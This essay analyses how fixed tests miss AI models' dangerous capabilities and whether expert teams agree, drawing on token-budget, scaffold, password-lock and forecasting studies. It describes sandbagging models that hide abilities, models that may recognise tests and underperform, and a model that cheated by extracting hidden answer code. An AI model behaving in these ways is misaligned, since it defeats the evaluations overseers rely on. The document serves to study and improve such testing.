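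Each developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including how it defines danger thresholds and uses third parties. Every year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's requirements on frameworks, reporting and audits, and assesses its internal controls. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it cannot make payment depend on the result.

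The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The act does not expressly grant access to the model or specify any test, scaffold, number of attempts or level of elicitation. A developer could write a framework that calls for a simple benchmark with one attempt per task, follow it exactly and receive a clean report without the auditor examining how much more an attacker could get from the model.

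Developers could still adopt a two-tier standard through their frameworks, which the act requires to describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice. The act does not require them to adopt any particular standard. But if a developer included expert probing in its framework and then skipped it, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

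## How much fixed tests miss, and whether the shortfall is predictable

The elicitation gap is the amount of a model's capability that a fixed test misses. A standard can use a safety margin to allow for even a large gap, but only if the gap is predictable. If stronger elicitation always added about 10 percentage points, a regulator with a danger threshold of 50% could treat any model that scored 40% or more on the fixed test as dangerous, and expert probing would add little. But if the gap is 3 points for one model and 60 for the next, or grows every year, a margin based on past models will be too small for some new ones.

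### Larger token budgets on cyber tasks

The clearest measurements come from raising token budgets, which testers can do without changing the rest of the protocol. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which the institute and the AI security company Irregular each ran models on private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary so that the model can keep working.

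AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older models did.

To show what this could mean for a danger threshold, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If the pattern continued for two more doublings, to 200 million tokens, the model would succeed about 41% of the time. This part of the gap is fairly predictable for a model whose curve testers have already measured. Measuring it is also affordable. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at the largest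 budget, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550.

Models differ in how much they gain from a larger token budget, which makes the shortfall harder to predict. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the most capable models' horizons from roughly 2 hours to 14. Over the past year, horizons also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, so the gap between the two budgets widened as models improved.

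The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others. When AISI described its cyber tasks in May, the longest took a person 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours probably relies on extrapolation. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens. Both were also well above AISI's earlier trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

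### Different tests, different gaps

Larger budgets matter much less on some tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They used the same scaffold throughout, with compaction, and let the models submit new answers repeatedly. They then compared the results at the budgets that published evaluations typically use with those at much larger ones:

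| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain across models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
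| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |

The size of the budget increase does not predict the gain. HealthBench scores barely changed with 625 times as many tokens, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 12 points with 78 times as many. The variation on FrontierMath is almost as large as the average gain, partly because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems, each worth more than 8 points.

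The size of the shortfall also depends on the starting budget. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because evaluators already use large budgets for them. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. A standards body could therefore remove part of the gap by choosing a larger starting budget, but it would not know how large a budget next year's models could use. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving on the cyber tasks at 50 million tokens.

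Gains also depend on whether the model can tell when it has failed. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it did not. AISI likewise thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming, mathematics and hacking. It may help less in biology, because a laboratory experiment can take weeks to show whether a plan worked. A margin based on token budgets in cyber tests could therefore be too large for biological tests. It also would not account for gains from other methods, such as the benchmark-specific scaffolds that McFadyen and colleagues deliberately left out.

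### One model with two scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both were on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC-AGI-3 is not a dangerous-capability test, but it gives an unusually clean comparison of the two scaffolds.

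The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize uses it to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapted scaffold also keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, and compacts the record when it gets long.

The gap between the scaffolds depended on how much reasoning the testers asked for. It was about 36 points at the maximum setting, about 62 with reasoning turned off, and about 81 at the low setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the adapted one. More spending did not explain the higher scores, since at the maximum setting the adapted scaffold's run cost about $17,300 and the standard scaffold's cost about $26,100.

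An earlier OpenAI model had shown a smaller gap in percentage points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company turned on retained reasoning and compaction. These are the developer's own figures, and ARC Prize tested Astra on different games. Even so, a regulator who added Sol's 25-point gain to Astra's 62.7% would have expected about 88%, well below the 98.6% Astra reached with the adapted scaffold at the same reasoning setting. Multiplying by Sol's ratio would have given about 181%, which is impossible.

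But this gap was at least partly foreseeable. OpenAI published its explanation in July, before ARC Prize tested Astra, and already used both settings in its own products. A rule like the one in the European code, that testers must match the tools a model has in normal use, would have led them to the better scaffold. Some of the shortfall in fixed tests therefore comes from leaving out known methods, which a standards body can add more easily than it can anticipate new ones.

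### Prompts and further training

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) compared several ways an attacker could use a fixed amount of computation on InterCode CTF, a collection of hacking challenges. Gradually improving the prompt worked better than running the same agent repeatedly. A test that just gives the agent more attempts can therefore miss part of what an attacker with modest computing resources would achieve.

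The gains were larger when the attacker could retry without changing the target. The gap for a given model therefore depends on the kind of target, so a standard would need a separate margin for each kind.

Further training could reveal more of a model's capabilities, particularly when its developer plans to publish the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained the company's gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating a threat, and for cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges.

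The trained versions of gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both areas. On biology, gpt-oss might slightly exceed other open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They are stronger evidence than a low score from a model without the additional training, because the researchers looked for the gap before deciding that it was acceptable. But they describe what one company could achieve with 2025 methods, and OpenAI cannot recall published weights if someone later finds a better method.

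### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

When researchers hide an ability themselves, they know the best possible score and can measure how much of the gap a method closes. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. One can measure success as:

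share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden performance.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that a little further training often recovered most of the performance that password-locked models lost without the password. One good example was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one part of a subject usually recovered performance on the rest too. Without good examples, the results were worse. Training on a weaker model's answers often left scores well below those achieved with the password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of demonstrating them, worked poorly on mathematics when the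 locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods, including activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally as it answers. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the earlier study found both prompting and further training could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on code. Steering failed on both, and the earlier study recommended further training.

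Le and colleagues then showed that a different form of steering could work. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it held back, then set the relevant values to their honest level instead of shifting them toward it. On 11 password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training. Adding random noise to the model's weights, a method from an earlier study, failed on all 11.

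They also tried their method on three locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two of them but only 44% on the third. So a verdict on a whole class of methods changed within about a year. The most that testers could recover may not have changed, because further training had already worked on such models in 2025.

In a small model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed low until they had moved the internal value about 61% of the way to its honest level, and then rose sharply. This matters for safety margins because a tester who had gone only halfway would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

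The method failed on models with circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts internal activity each time the model runs. Settings that undid one kind of hiding, such as an instruction to answer badly, did not undo another, such as training the model to perform well only when given a password. The method also needs a sample of honest behaviour for comparison, which a tester with an unfamiliar model may not have.

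Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues had the same advantage in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). They gave four models an incentive to answer wrongly, then switched off the components whose links to related components were weakened most relative to when the models answered honestly. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random components did on average, but the size of the gain varied by model.

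Abilities hidden by a password lock only partly resemble naturally hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the lock may be a simple switch, whereas a naturally hidden ability can depend on context in more complicated ways. The training used to lock a model may also make its hidden ability unusually easy to bring out. When the team locked small models from the start of training instead of adding the lock later, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

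These experiments also leave out any gain from tools or scaffolds, so a recovery rate of 95% does not mean that testers usually find 95% of what an ordinary model can do.

### One set of runs, three results

A fixed test can give very different results depending on how testers score the runs, even with the same model, tasks and scaffold. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

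| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the run out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

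METR's largest figure is at least 24 times its smallest, a bigger difference than the six- or sevenfold increase in horizon that AISI got from larger token budgets. This spread is not an elicitation gap, because METR did not search for a better protocol. It still affects any safety margin, since a regulator has to decide which score to add the margin to.

The right scoring rule for a danger threshold depends on the harm. A criminal using an agent to break into a company's network doesn't have to follow the test's rules, so a forbidden shortcut that would also work on a real network should count as a success. Reading the answer from a hidden file in the test software should not count as success at the original task, because a real target has no such file, though it may still show that the agent can get around restrictions. A standard can settle many of these cases in advance, but testers will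 have to judge new kinds of cheating as they appear.

### Setting a safety margin

Suppose a regulator has measured the elicitation gap on ten past models and found values from 4 to 14 points. A cautious rule would use the largest gap, so with a danger threshold of 50%, any model that scored 36% or more on the fixed test would need extra safeguards.

If the next model's gap comes from the same distribution as the others, each of the 11 gaps is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the new one exceeds 14 points is then 1 in 11, or about 9%. The regulator would need measurements from 19 past models to reduce that chance to 5%, and from 99 to reduce it to 1%.

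This calculation fails if newer models have larger gaps, as AISI found on its cyber tasks. Suppose the time horizon under a fixed budget doubles every five months, while the trend under a larger budget is 60% steeper. After a year, the fixed-budget horizon will have grown by a factor of about 5.3 and the larger-budget horizon by a factor of about 14.3. A safety margin that was exactly right at the start of the year would then be too small by a factor of 2.7.

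The margin can also become too small for a single model after the test. Suppose a model scores 30% on the fixed test, and experts get it to 40% with the best methods available at the time. The 10-point gap is within the 14-point margin, so the regulator clears the model. Eight months later, someone publishes a better scaffold, and the same model reaches 58% with it. The gap is now 28 points, although neither the model nor the fixed test has changed.

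If e*ₜ is the best protocol that anyone knows at time t, the known gap is:

gₜ(m) = s(m, e*ₜ) − s(m, e₀)

As long as the old protocols remain available, gₜ can rise but not fall. A margin based on gaps measured when models were released covers only what attackers could do at the time. To protect the public for as long as a model is in use, the margin must also cover methods invented later.

A much larger margin would not solve the problem. A better scaffold and repeated attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of software flaw from 5% to 100%, so covering that gain would take a margin of 95 points. Subtracting 95 points from a threshold of 50% gives a negative number, so even a model that failed every task would need extra safeguards.

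A regulator could instead set a time limit on each result and require a new test when a substantially better method appears. This helps only while the developer still controls the weights. The regulator could also set a margin for each model by measuring how its results change with larger budgets, several scaffolds and further training. That would probably be more accurate than one margin for all models, but it gives up much of the simplicity of a fixed test.

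No single margin looks safe across models and tasks on present evidence. But that evidence comes mostly from cyber tasks and harmless benchmarks over a short period, and the gap for some biological tests could be small and steady.

### Retesting old models with new methods

The most direct way to find out is to keep testing the same models as methods improve, and to do this for several generations. A hypothetical record for a test with a danger threshold of 50% might look like this:

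| Model | Fixed test | Best method at release | Best method one year later | Best method two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 10% | 18% | 21% | 22% |
| Second generation | 20% | 30% | 41% | 44% |
| Third generation | 30% | 45% | 68% | Not yet known |

The first model's gap grew from 8 points at release to 12 two years later. The second model's gap reached 24 points after two years, and the third's reached 38 after only one. A 15-point margin, which might have seemed enough to a regulator who had seen only the first model, would have been too small for the other two. If all three gaps had levelled off between 10 and 14 points, the case for a fixed test with a margin would be much stronger.

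Existing studies supply only parts of such a record. The GPT-5.6 Sol retest followed one model over a few weeks, while Le and colleagues studied abilities that researchers had hidden. McFadyen and colleagues applied the same methods to three generations of models from each of two companies, but at only one point in time. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving as budgets grew. This suggests that retesting only old models would underestimate how much new methods can improve newer ones.

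A full study would need continued access to models that developers might otherwise retire, including versions without safeguards. It would also need tasks that nobody had used to develop the new methods. Old models cannot have trained on answers published after their training ended, but testers would still have to keep an agent from finding those answers online.

The study should cover each type of danger separately, since a steady gap in biology would not justify a fixed margin for cyber tasks. It would also take time, because even if gaps came from a stable distribution, a margin equal to the largest gap among three models would have a one-in-four chance of being too small for the next model.

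## Whether different expert teams reach the same verdict

A regulator who can't rely on a safety margin needs experts to find what the fixed test missed. But if a model's rating depends on which experts the regulator hires, developers can reasonably challenge it and the public will have little reason to trust it. Regulators can justify using expert probing to rate models only if competent teams with the same model and resources usually reach the same verdict.

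A verdict is a judgment about whether a particular kind of attacker could get the model to the danger threshold. Teams can reach the same verdict by different methods. If the threshold is a success rate of 50%, a team that reaches 55% with a new scaffold agrees with one that reaches 70% through further training. Teams can also reach different verdicts with almost identical prompts, if one scores 49% and the other 51%.

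Agreement between teams matters most when one team finds no dangerous capability, because the other teams then have no successful protocol to rerun. A regulator would want to know how often another team would have found one.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which government institutes test the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), held its first exercise in October and November 2024. Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights are public, on ordinary benchmarks.

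On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their results still differed by more than 5 percentage points. After sharing code and logs, they traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's output and to how their software picked out its final answers. After they fixed these problems, the Singapore team's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British team's 94.8% and the American team's 96.4%.

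The teams also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. This time they deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time writing detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others gave basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British team's. With a threshold of 80, the American team would have reported that the model had the ability, and the other two that it did not. More runs would not have removed the difference, since the American and British teams put their uncertainty at 0.3 and 0.4 points.

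The disagreement on GSM8K came from a fault that colleagues could find and remove, but the one on SQuAD2.0 came from a difference in effort, which is the kind of disagreement that people running worst-case tests have to worry about.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise with cyber tests that are closer to dangerous-capability tests. The UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking challenges, InterCode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). The institutes first agreed on a baseline with ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. They then divided the variations among themselves and changed one setting at a time.

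Most changes made little difference. A statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python code, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead, although they used many more tokens. If agents can work around a missing tool, teams with different scaffolds may reach the same verdict more often than the differences in their methods would suggest.

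Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. Seah and colleagues think Model F's rate didn't drop because its other settings already restricted its choice to likely words. A team that copied one model's temperature to the other without checking those settings could get a worse score and not know why.

Differences like these can change a verdict when a model scores close to the threshold. With three prompts, Model E averaged 67.5%, 62.0% and 62.8% on InterCode. All three scores would be above a threshold of 50%, but only the first would be above 65%. On Cybench, both models averaged between about 8% and 11% whichever prompt the institutes used, so a team using any of these prompts would have put both models below a threshold of 20%.

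Evidence of this kind also goes out of date quickly. Both models in the exercise stopped gaining much from extra tokens before they had used 1 million, whereas the newer models in AISI's later cyber tests were still improving at 50 million. A skilled team has more to find in a stronger model, so teams that agree about weak models may not agree about stronger ones.

Comparisons between a developer's tests and an outside institute's could add to this evidence, but would often be hard to interpret. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers restrict outside evaluators' access to model details and give them very little time. Suppose a developer spends eight weeks testing a model with full access to its internals, while an institute gets two weeks and access only through a programming interface. If the developer finds a capability that the institute misses, the extra time and access may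 explain the entire difference. OpenAI's retest of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 is easier to interpret because the company could identify the two settings that made the difference, but OpenAI already knew the result it was trying to improve on.

### An experiment with sealed verdicts

The institutes worked together in both exercises, with the three teams in 2024 meeting every week and the institutes in the later exercise dividing up the work. Neither exercise had teams search the same model for its maximum ability without seeing each other's results. An experiment that did this might use five teams from different organisations and 12 models to test for one capability, such as breaking into a company's network.

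For each model, every team would get the same version without safeguards, 20 business days, the same compute budget and the same description of the attacker. The teams would register their plans in advance, as NAAIMES recommends for evaluations generally, and would have no contact with each other. At the end, each team would freeze its best protocol, run it on unseen tasks with a common grader, and give the organiser a sealed verdict on whether the model reached the threshold. The organiser would open the verdicts together and rerun every protocol. The 60 searches would take the five teams about a year and, at $200,000 per search, cost $12 million.

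The models need careful selection. If most are far below the threshold, the teams will agree on nearly all of them, and the experiment will reveal little about the cases that regulators find difficult. The results might look like this:

| Number of models | Teams that found the capability | Pairs of teams that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 40% |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

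Overall, 80% of pairs agreed, which sounds reassuring. But a third of all the verdicts were positive, so teams that voted at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 56% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Even 0.55 overstates how well the teams agreed, because on the four disputed models only 40% of pairs of teams agreed, the lowest figure possible with five teams and two verdicts.

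A regulator would benefit most from knowing how much a single team misses. At least one team found the capability in six models. Five teams examined each of these models, and 20 of the 30 examinations found it. A regulator who had hired one of the teams at random would therefore have missed the capability in a third of these models on average. Hiring two teams would have reduced that share to about 13%, and hiring three to about 3%. If real results were similar, a regulator could decide how many teams to hire based on how serious a missed capability would be.

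These figures leave out any capability that all five teams missed. Agreement between teams can't reveal these misses, and weak teams can agree as often as strong ones. If each team has an independent chance q of finding a capability that is there, two teams agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². That is 82% whether q is 90% or 10%, because two weak teams usually both find nothing. The organiser should therefore include some models with a known capability, such as models that researchers have trained to hide one, and retest the other models when better methods appear.

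The teams should also agree beforehand on how detailed a verdict should be. In another part of the joint exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, Seah and colleagues compared human and AI judges by whether they passed or failed an agent. If a person thought the agent had partly carried out a harmful task and the AI judge thought it had finished, both gave a fail, which counted as agreement. This would suit a single danger threshold, but not a rating with several levels, where partial and complete success might lead to different safeguards.

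### Scoring an attack in points

Certifiers of security products have long based decisions on open-ended attacks. Common Criteria, a set of international standards for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls, combines repeatable tests with an open-ended search for weaknesses. Evaluators check that a developer's test instructions are detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the tests. Their own search for weaknesses relies partly on experience. The Common Criteria (2022) methodology calls this experience-based search "not reproducible in approach", but requires evaluators to document the weaknesses they find so that others can repeat the conclusions.

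The methodology sets a minimum for what evaluators must know. At the lower levels of assurance, they should be familiar with flaws reported in security bulletins and on mailing lists. At the higher levels, they should also search conference papers and university theses. An authority monitors their work, but the evaluators still decide where to look and which attacks to try.

Evaluators then rate each successful attack by the effort it took. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the points used to rate attacks on devices such as payment terminals. The EU's certification group had endorsed this version, but the European Commission had not yet made it binding at publication. Evaluators score the effort of discovering an attack separately from that of repeating it on another device with step-by-step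 instructions.

Suppose an expert spends three weeks working out how to get past the casing of a payment terminal without setting off its alarm. The expert uses a milling machine, two working samples and technical documents that the manufacturer gives out only on request. A less skilled thief could then follow the expert's instructions with an ordinary drill, but would need several hours alone with a terminal in use.

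| Factor | Discovering the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 3 | Up to a day | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 2 | Proficient | 1 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents | 2 | Nothing further | 0 |
| Access to samples | Two functional samples | 3 | One fully operational device | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Standard | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Less than a day | 3 |
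| Total | | 13 | | 12 |

The attack scores 25 points in all. Under ENISA's scale, a total of 14 to 15.5 means the product resists attackers of basic potential, 16 to 24.5 enhanced-basic, 25 to 34.5 moderate, and 35 or more high. A total below 14 earns no rating. If this is the easiest attack the laboratory can find, the terminal resists attackers of moderate potential.

A second laboratory might accept every step of the attack and still give a different rating. If it thought the thief could finish in under an hour, time would score 0 instead of 2 and window of opportunity 1 instead of 3. The total would fall to 21, which is only enhanced-basic. Such disagreements are likely because evaluators often estimate the effort of repeating an attack without actually repeating it.

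ENISA settles disagreements over ratings through a set procedure. The laboratory explains its figures in a report, the developer can challenge them, and the certification body decides if the two can't agree. This gives every product one official rating, but it doesn't measure how often laboratories working separately would reach the same one. The rating also depends on which attacks the laboratory found, so a team that missed an easier attack would rate the product too high even if it added up the points correctly.

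The European standard EN 17640 also controls how long evaluators spend. According to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the standard defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, including penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a product. Two laboratories following it should put similar effort into testing a product, which removes one cause of disagreement, but they can still have different ideas about how to break in.

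### Safes and banks

Burglary ratings for safes take a simpler approach. Under UL 687, a standard from the American testing company Underwriters Laboratories, a safe earns a TL-15 rating if its door withstands 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools and portable power tools. TL-30 doubles the time and adds tools such as abrasive cutting wheels. Only time spent working on the safe counts, so the testers can stop to plan their next move. The standard sets which tools they may use, how long they have and what counts as getting in, but the testers decide where to drill and in what order to use the tools.

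The European standard EN 1143-1 scores a safe's resistance instead of setting one time limit. Testers multiply the minutes they spend using each tool by that tool's coefficient, then add the tool's fixed value. For example, 20 minutes with a tool whose coefficient is 10 and whose fixed value is 15 would give the safe 215 resistance units. A team that works quickly with a heavy tool may therefore get a similar score to one that works slowly with a light tool.

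These rules make crews more alike in everything except skill, so a more skilful crew could still open a TL-15 safe in 12 minutes. A safe earns its certificate when one laboratory's crew fails to open it, and no second crew has to confirm the result. That is tolerable partly because the laboratory's crews attack safes for a living, and a burglar with the same tools will rarely do better. Regulators can't assume that people attacking AI models will rarely do better than the testers.

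The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. A specialist provider studies who is likely to attack the firm and how. A red team then imitates those attackers on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the firm supervises, but the staff who defend the systems don't know about the test. The rules set the scope, roles, minimum length and reports, while the red team chooses how to break in.

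This kind of test has no pass mark. It ends with a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the authority confirms that the firm followed the required procedure. If one red team gets in through a supplier and another through a stolen password, their findings don't conflict, and the bank has to fix both weaknesses. A regulator applying a danger threshold has to decide whether an AI model crosses it, so it would have to resolve any disagreement between teams on that question. But the bank test would be a good template for probing meant mainly to improve a developer's safeguards.

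### Where the comparison with AI fails

Agreement between expert teams is better evidence about a safe than about an AI model. A safe door is equally thick whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model may recognise a test and underperform, and it may do so for every team. Five teams could then all wrongly conclude that a capability is absent.

Safes and AI models also differ in how much effort it takes to repeat an attack. Each burglar has to carry the tools to the safe and do the drilling, but an attack on an AI model may consist of a prompt and some software, which anyone can copy. If the first attacker spends 400 hours developing it and 99 others each need five minutes to use it, the average effort across all 100 is about four hours. The first attacker's effort is therefore a very poor guide to how hard the attack will be for the next person.

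Under ENISA's scale, adding the two scores together would hide this difference. Suppose an expert needs a month to develop a prompt and scaffold for a cyberattack, using public information, an ordinary computer and a subscription to the model. That would score 10 points. Someone with no expertise could then repeat it within an hour for 6 points, 4 of them for access to the model. The total of 16 would count as resistance to enhanced-basic attackers, although any subscriber could now carry out the attack. (ENISA's scheme covers hardware, and its guidance on software attacks is still to come, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

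The separate scores at least make the problem visible. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, from the European certification group SOG-IS, says that as of version 3.1, certifiers no longer score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition in general Common Criteria evaluations. SOG-IS and ENISA, which based its rules on this document, still score them separately for security boxes because users need to know how much easier an attack becomes once someone publishes a script.

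Under another ENISA rule, when an evaluator develops a new attack technique that works on other products, the certification body decides when the technique counts as established. After that, the time and expertise spent developing it earn no points. In the AI example, this would remove 5 points and leave 11, too few for any rating. A standard for AI could go further and judge a model mainly by the effort needed to repeat the attack, unless the developer can detect and block repeat attempts, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

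Cheap copying also helps testers, because it would make agreement between teams easier to study for AI models than for safes. Any number of teams can start from the same copy of a model, whereas a safe that one crew has drilled is no use to the next. The organiser of the sealed experiment can also rerun every successful protocol for little more than the cost of computation.

### Forecasting from the tail of a sample

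Statistical methods can make the verdict depend less on which experts a regulator hires, at least for searches that consist of many similar attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used results from a small set of queries to predict how the most dangerous query in a much larger set would perform.

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a dangerous answer to it. A model that refuses almost every time may still comply once in 1,000 attempts, so testers learn much more from measuring this probability than from seeing a single refusal. The risk in a large set of queries often comes from the few with the highest probabilities, known as the tail of the distribution.

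Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If the tail has a shape that statisticians call Gumbel, the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ(n) + b

Here, ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n reaches. The researchers fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the small set, then extend the line to larger values of n.

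For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1% (10⁻³), and one in 1,000 has at least 1% (10⁻²). The exponent shrank by a third when n grew tenfold. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, giving 10⁻¹·³³ and then 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹. A tester who had seen nothing above 1% in 1,000 queries would therefore expect the most dangerous of 100,000 queries to elicit the behavior about 13% of the time.

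To check such forecasts, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models, each before and after it was trained to act as an assistant. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

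The tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

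A tenfold error can still be too large for a danger threshold, since a forecast of 5% would be compatible with anything from 0.5% to 50%. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled full answers and looked for a key term anywhere in the text, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four, so a regulator relying on them would still reach the wrong verdict in the fourth.

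The method could also help experts plan a search. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether a fixed budget would be better spent on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choices based on the forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often right. When the choice changed the result by more than a factor of 100, they were correct 79% of the time.

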